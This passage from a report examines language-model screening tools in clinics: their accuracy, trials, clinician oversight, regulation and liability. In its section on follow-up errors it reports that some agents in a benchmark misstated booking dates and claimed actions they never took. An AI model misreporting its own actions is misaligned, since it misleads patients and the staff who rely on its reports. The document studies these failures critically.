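Clinics can instead use the AI features their record-system company sells, but the company decides what those features do. Shah and colleagues note that Epic offers different tools for different jobs and roles. A pathologist, for example, cannot use the summaries Epic provides for doctors preparing for clinic visits. A practice that wants to screen for memory problems may have to wait for the company to offer a screen, and may have little say over its prompt or threshold.

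The hardest part of the process depends on the organization's size. A practice with 1,000 patients would get about 116 flags a year, or two or three a week. A nurse could review a year's flags in under 20 hours, and the practice could even manage with a printed list. Its main difficulty is getting the notes to the model. A large hospital may have engineers who can do that, but it then has to find staff to review thousands of flags.

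Even with engineers, approval takes time. Duke's security review of Scout ran from January to April 2026. The reviewers could not make the tool leak one patient's data into another's, but they found problems to fix. One was that an early standalone version did not check for itself which patients' records a user had permission to see.

The same divide may exist nationally. *The Deployment Gap*, a web article, summarises Hwang and colleagues' study of 3,560 US hospitals, in which the best predictor of AI use was a hospital's ability to exchange data with other systems. Hospitals in areas short of mental-health staff were 60% less likely to have AI. The ability to exchange data may partly reflect a hospital's size and wealth, so better connections alone might not close the gap.

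### Effects on patients' health

Stanford's published studies of its surgical and infection screens did not measure whether patients did better. Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events in six months of use, but they had no comparison group. They suggest comparing complications, length of stay and costs before and after the tool arrived. That comparison would also include the effects of any other change in surgery over the same period. Starting the tool in different departments on randomly assigned dates would be a fairer test.

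Duke ran a randomised trial of Scout. Participants completed chart tasks in 38% less time with the tool, and their answers were at least as accurate as without it. The trial did not measure patients' health.

Wang and colleagues cite studies in which surgical co-management reduced complications and shortened hospital stays, which is some indirect evidence that a tool that brings more eligible patients into the service could help them. But the patients whom hospitalists overlook may be less ill than those they notice, and may gain less. Coren and colleagues cite the US Preventive Services Task Force as saying that there is no evidence that screening teenagers for depression improves health by itself.

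A trial that measured health outcomes would have to be very large. Suppose researchers assigned 5,000 patients to the tool and 5,000 to usual care, with 100 true cases in each group. If the tool found 90 cases and half of those patients got follow-up, 45 would be treated. If usual care treated 25, the tool would add 20. If treatment prevented one serious outcome for every four people treated, the tool would prevent five more than usual care, too few for the trial to reliably tell from chance. The trial could more easily detect the difference in the number of patients treated, so it could at least show whether the tool changes who gets care.

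## Running the tool without a clinician's check

Staff who follow up every flag see only the patients the tool flagged, though they may feel that they are supervising the tool. In the clinic of 10,000 patients, nobody checks the tool's results for the 8,840 people it leaves unflagged. If the clinic also stops checking flags, the results for the other 1,160 go unchecked too.

### Reviewing everyone, only the flags, or nobody

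Suppose a clinician who spends ten minutes on a chart recognises 80% of true cases and correctly rules out the condition in 95% of other patients, regardless of how the tool labels them. The tool has its usual sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 200 patients have the condition.

| Clinicians review | Charts read | Hours | Cases followed up (of 200) | People followed up needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
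| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,667 | 160 | 490 |
| Flags only | 1,160 | 193 | 144 | 49 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 180 | 980 |

Using the tool without a clinician's review finds the most cases, because no clinician dismisses a correct flag, but it leaves all 980 false alarms. Having a clinician review the flags removes nearly all the false alarms, but the clinician also dismisses correct flags for 36 patients, and the tool has already missed another 20.

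If clinicians also read the unflagged charts, they find 16 of those 20 patients. This takes another 1,473 hours, or about $11,050 per extra case at $120 an hour, compared with about $161 per case when they read only the flagged charts. Few clinics could justify that expense, so most will review only the flagged charts.

The table assumes that the clinician ignores the tool's label. If so, the tool adds nothing when the clinician reviews every chart, because the clinician would reach the same decisions without it. The tool helps only if clinicians give its labels some weight, and then they will sometimes accept wrong ones.

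If no clinician checks the tool's results, it needs high specificity to avoid flagging healthy patients and high sensitivity to avoid missing sick ones. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* (Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detected every case of epilepsy in one study but had a specificity of 26.7%. At that rate it would flag about 7,180 of the clinic's 9,800 healthy patients, so it is unsuitable for making referrals without review.

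Patients with sparse charts are most at risk when clinicians review only flagged cases. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system gave a definite answer more often than the evidence supported. A memory screen that did the same would report no concern for a woman whose notes never mention her memory. If the screen could also answer "not enough information", the clinic could send her a questionnaire.

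### Twenty-one models on staged cases

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each case began with the patient's history, then added examination findings and laboratory results. At each stage the models answered questions that could have several correct options. The questions covered the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

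Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information, but failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet be relied on for unsupervised decisions that reach patients directly.

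The 80% failure rate is due in large part to strict scoring. A model passed a question only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, it passes the question with a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and fails 80% of the time. Overall accuracy, which seems to give partial credit, was between 81% and 90%. On that measure, models scored only about eight percentage points lower on differential-diagnosis questions than on questions about which tests to order.

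The test has limited bearing on screening, because a screening tool usually answers one yes-or-no question and does not have to list every possible illness. The result is most relevant to a chatbot that questions a new patient with a vague complaint. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores. The cases were public and may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised the scores. No clinicians took the test for comparison.

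Even there, the evidence is mixed. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, a 2026 study in *Science* compared a model with physicians on 76 emergency-department cases. The model's lead was largest at initial triage, when staff know least about the patient. Its diagnosis at that stage was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

### When patients supply the information

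A tool that questions patients depends on what they tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The other 301 used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

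Each participant acted out one or two of ten medical scenarios that doctors had written, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
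|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a model had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right action about as often.

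The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap has two causes. The model did not receive all the information it needed, which cut its success rate from about 95% to between 66% and 73%. Participants then failed to pick the right condition from those the model had mentioned. A screening chatbot avoids much of the second problem because software, rather than the patient, determines whether to raise a flag. Missing information is still a problem, although a fixed questionnaire such as HopeBot's reduces it because everyone answers the same questions.

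Vendors cannot measure this loss by having another model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried that, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario did not predict real people's scores.

The models in the study date from 2024, and the participants were not ill. Newer products still miss emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It advised patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if family or friends in the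 case played down the symptoms. Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the service did better when cases included vital signs or laboratory results, which favours tools that can read the chart.

Error rates were lower in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk answers from each chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in four, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. The questions differed from those put to ChatGPT Health, so comparing the two results does not show whether chatbots have improved. With a sample of 50, ChatGPT-5.5's true error rate could also be as high as 19%.

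### Two trials with real patients

In a 2025 study at a primary care practice in Boston, 100 adults typed answers to questions from AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent-care visit (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician. Its list included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and put it first in 55.

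A physician watched each of the 100 conversations live and could stop it if the patient was at risk. None had to, which is compatible with a true rate of stops of up to about 3.6%. On three occasions the physician spoke to the patient to clarify or correct something, including a past operation that AMIE had described as upcoming.

The practice had excluded patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or wanted help with their mental health. Two people still got through because the recorded reason for their visit differed from what they wanted to discuss, a pregnancy-related problem for one and a mental health problem for the other. A screening chatbot without a supervisor would need its own way of noticing such patients. The team also switched to a smaller, faster Gemini model after 50 conversations, so the trial tested each version with only about 50 patients.

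*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial at two hospitals in western China. It randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot alone, use it with a staff member's help, or go straight to a specialist. The chatbot took a history in about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it.

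Patients who used the chatbot alone had much the same results as those who had help, which the authors regard as confirmation that it can operate autonomously. Here, "autonomously" means without a helper beside the patient. Every patient still saw a specialist, and the main outcomes were consultation time and patients' and doctors' ratings of the experience. Neither trial tested whether a chatbot can safely decide that someone does not need to see a clinician.

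### Results in the wrong patient's chart

A standalone tool also has to write its result in the right chart. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* tested whether AI agents detect that a record belongs to someone else. The agents copied diagnosis codes from emergency visits into patients' records and could answer "UNKNOWN" if unsure. The researchers altered one visit in a batch of ten by swapping in another patient's identifying details, changing one digit of the record number, or changing the age.

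The six models usually copied the code despite the mismatch. GPT-4.1 answered "UNKNOWN" in 17.4% of runs with swapped details and never detected the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano detected 4.4% of the swaps and under 1% of the smaller changes, and GPT-5-chat detected no mismatches.

When a screening tool writes a flag to the wrong patient's chart, a healthy person is flagged and the person with the condition is missed. Having a clinician review flags would probably not fix this, because the clinician would find no sign of the condition in the chart, dismiss the flag as a false alarm, and never learn which patient it belonged to. Ordinary code can prevent most of these errors by checking that the record number and date of birth match before it writes to a chart.

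Errors can also enter the notes before the screening tool reads them. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations. One note described a patient named John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman", and another replaced ibuprofen with a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The paper points out that a scribe connected to the patient's record would not need to guess age or sex.

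Tools that act on their own flags can also fail at the follow-up. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), some agents told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the booking system had returned July 3. Weaker agents sometimes reported actions they had never taken. A clinic that lets a tool book memory tests should therefore confirm each booking in the appointment system rather than rely on the tool's message.

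Large workloads add to these risks. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with five clinical tasks in a batch to 16.6% with 80. When each task went to a separate agent, accuracy with 80 tasks was 65.3%. An overnight screen should therefore handle each patient in a separate request.

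### Comparing the tool with usual care

Usual care misses many patients too. Hospitalists at Stanford identified only 55% of patients eligible for surgical co-management, and nurses at Cedars-Sinai flagged about half as many coded malnutrition cases as the software did. A tool that misses 10% of cases may therefore be an improvement.

Suppose the clinic's staff already find 110 of the 200 cases (55%). Replacing that work with the tool would raise the number to 180. But if the two methods miss patients independently, staff would have found 11 of the 20 people the tool misses, and those 11 would be worse off. Using both methods would find 191 cases.

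A tool does little harm by not flagging people if nobody was checking their charts for the condition and nothing else about their care changes. It can do harm if it replaces an existing check or if a doctor takes the absence of a flag as reassurance. A doctor who hears that a patient has started forgetting to pay bills should order a memory test regardless of the tool's result. Marks and colleagues, whose models found many missed diagnoses, still recommend using the models only to sort charts before a clinician reads them.

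For people who have no clinician, the comparison is with how well they manage on their own at home. That standard is low. Across all four groups in Bean and colleagues' study, participants chose the right action only 43% of the time, and the 2024 models did not improve on that standard.

### When the reviewer doesn't check

A clinician's check protects patients only if the clinician does it. In the Boston trial, clinicians said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned after seeing patients that they had had no chance to read AMIE's output beforehand. In the Chinese trial, specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each chatbot report, which is long enough to pick up a suggestion but too short to compare it with the patient's history.

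Tao and colleagues looked for signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. They trained software to distinguish doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on those who had not, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the doctors read the reports on the patient's phone, a setup meant to stop them copying the text, and many of their notes were blank. A flag inside the record system, with a button to accept it, would make it easier for doctors to agree without thinking.

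Clinicians can also err by rejecting good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In another study, doctors using a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. Screening staff who reject correct flags would miss some of the cases the tool finds.

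In other work, a clinician's check makes a large difference. Gorenshtein and colleagues describe a study of reports on nerve and muscle tests in which the AI's own reports scored 0.70 for quality. When physicians corrected the AI's work, the reports scored 0.94, the same as reports physicians wrote without the AI.

A clinic can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing deliberately mislabeled charts into their normal work, with their agreement, and removing those charts before anyone acts on them. If reviewers correct only 12 of 20 wrong labels, the review catches about 60% of such errors, and managers should not count it as full supervision.

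### When the tool is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
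- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. In the revision, the FDA also says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

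A tool that flags a patient to a doctor and quotes the chart sentences behind the flag could qualify for the exemption. Quoted sentences are a better basis for review than the model's explanation, which may not reflect how it reached the answer. A tool that clears patients on its own fits the exemption poorly, because no professional reviews the basis for those results. A chatbot that gives its result straight to the patient falls outside the exemption, which covers only recommendations to professionals.

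The FDA does authorise standalone screening. In 2018 it allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them, but IDx-DR is not a language model. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the subject in November 2025. A clinic can look up the exact product a vendor is offering in the FDA's published list of authorised AI devices.

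European Union law has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an independent body's assessment before sale, with stricter requirements if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The EU's AI Act will also require makers of such devices to design them so that people can oversee them, recognise over-reliance and override the output. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

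European data protection law also limits solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a clinic whose staff approve every flag without reading the chart.

### Who is liable

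If a clinician reviewed a flag that leads to harm, American courts generally ask whether the clinician met the professional standard of care, which still applies when they use software. If no clinician saw the result, a claim is more likely to concern how the clinic chose, tested and monitored the tool, or a defect in the product. Courts have decided few such cases, so the outcome is hard to predict. Under American Medical Association policy, developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. A clinic can ask for these terms in its contract, but a vendor may refuse to cover a tool whose prompt or threshold the clinic has changed.

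The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products sold from December 9, 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for defects that its own updates introduce after the sale, which matters for tools whose vendors replace the underlying model.
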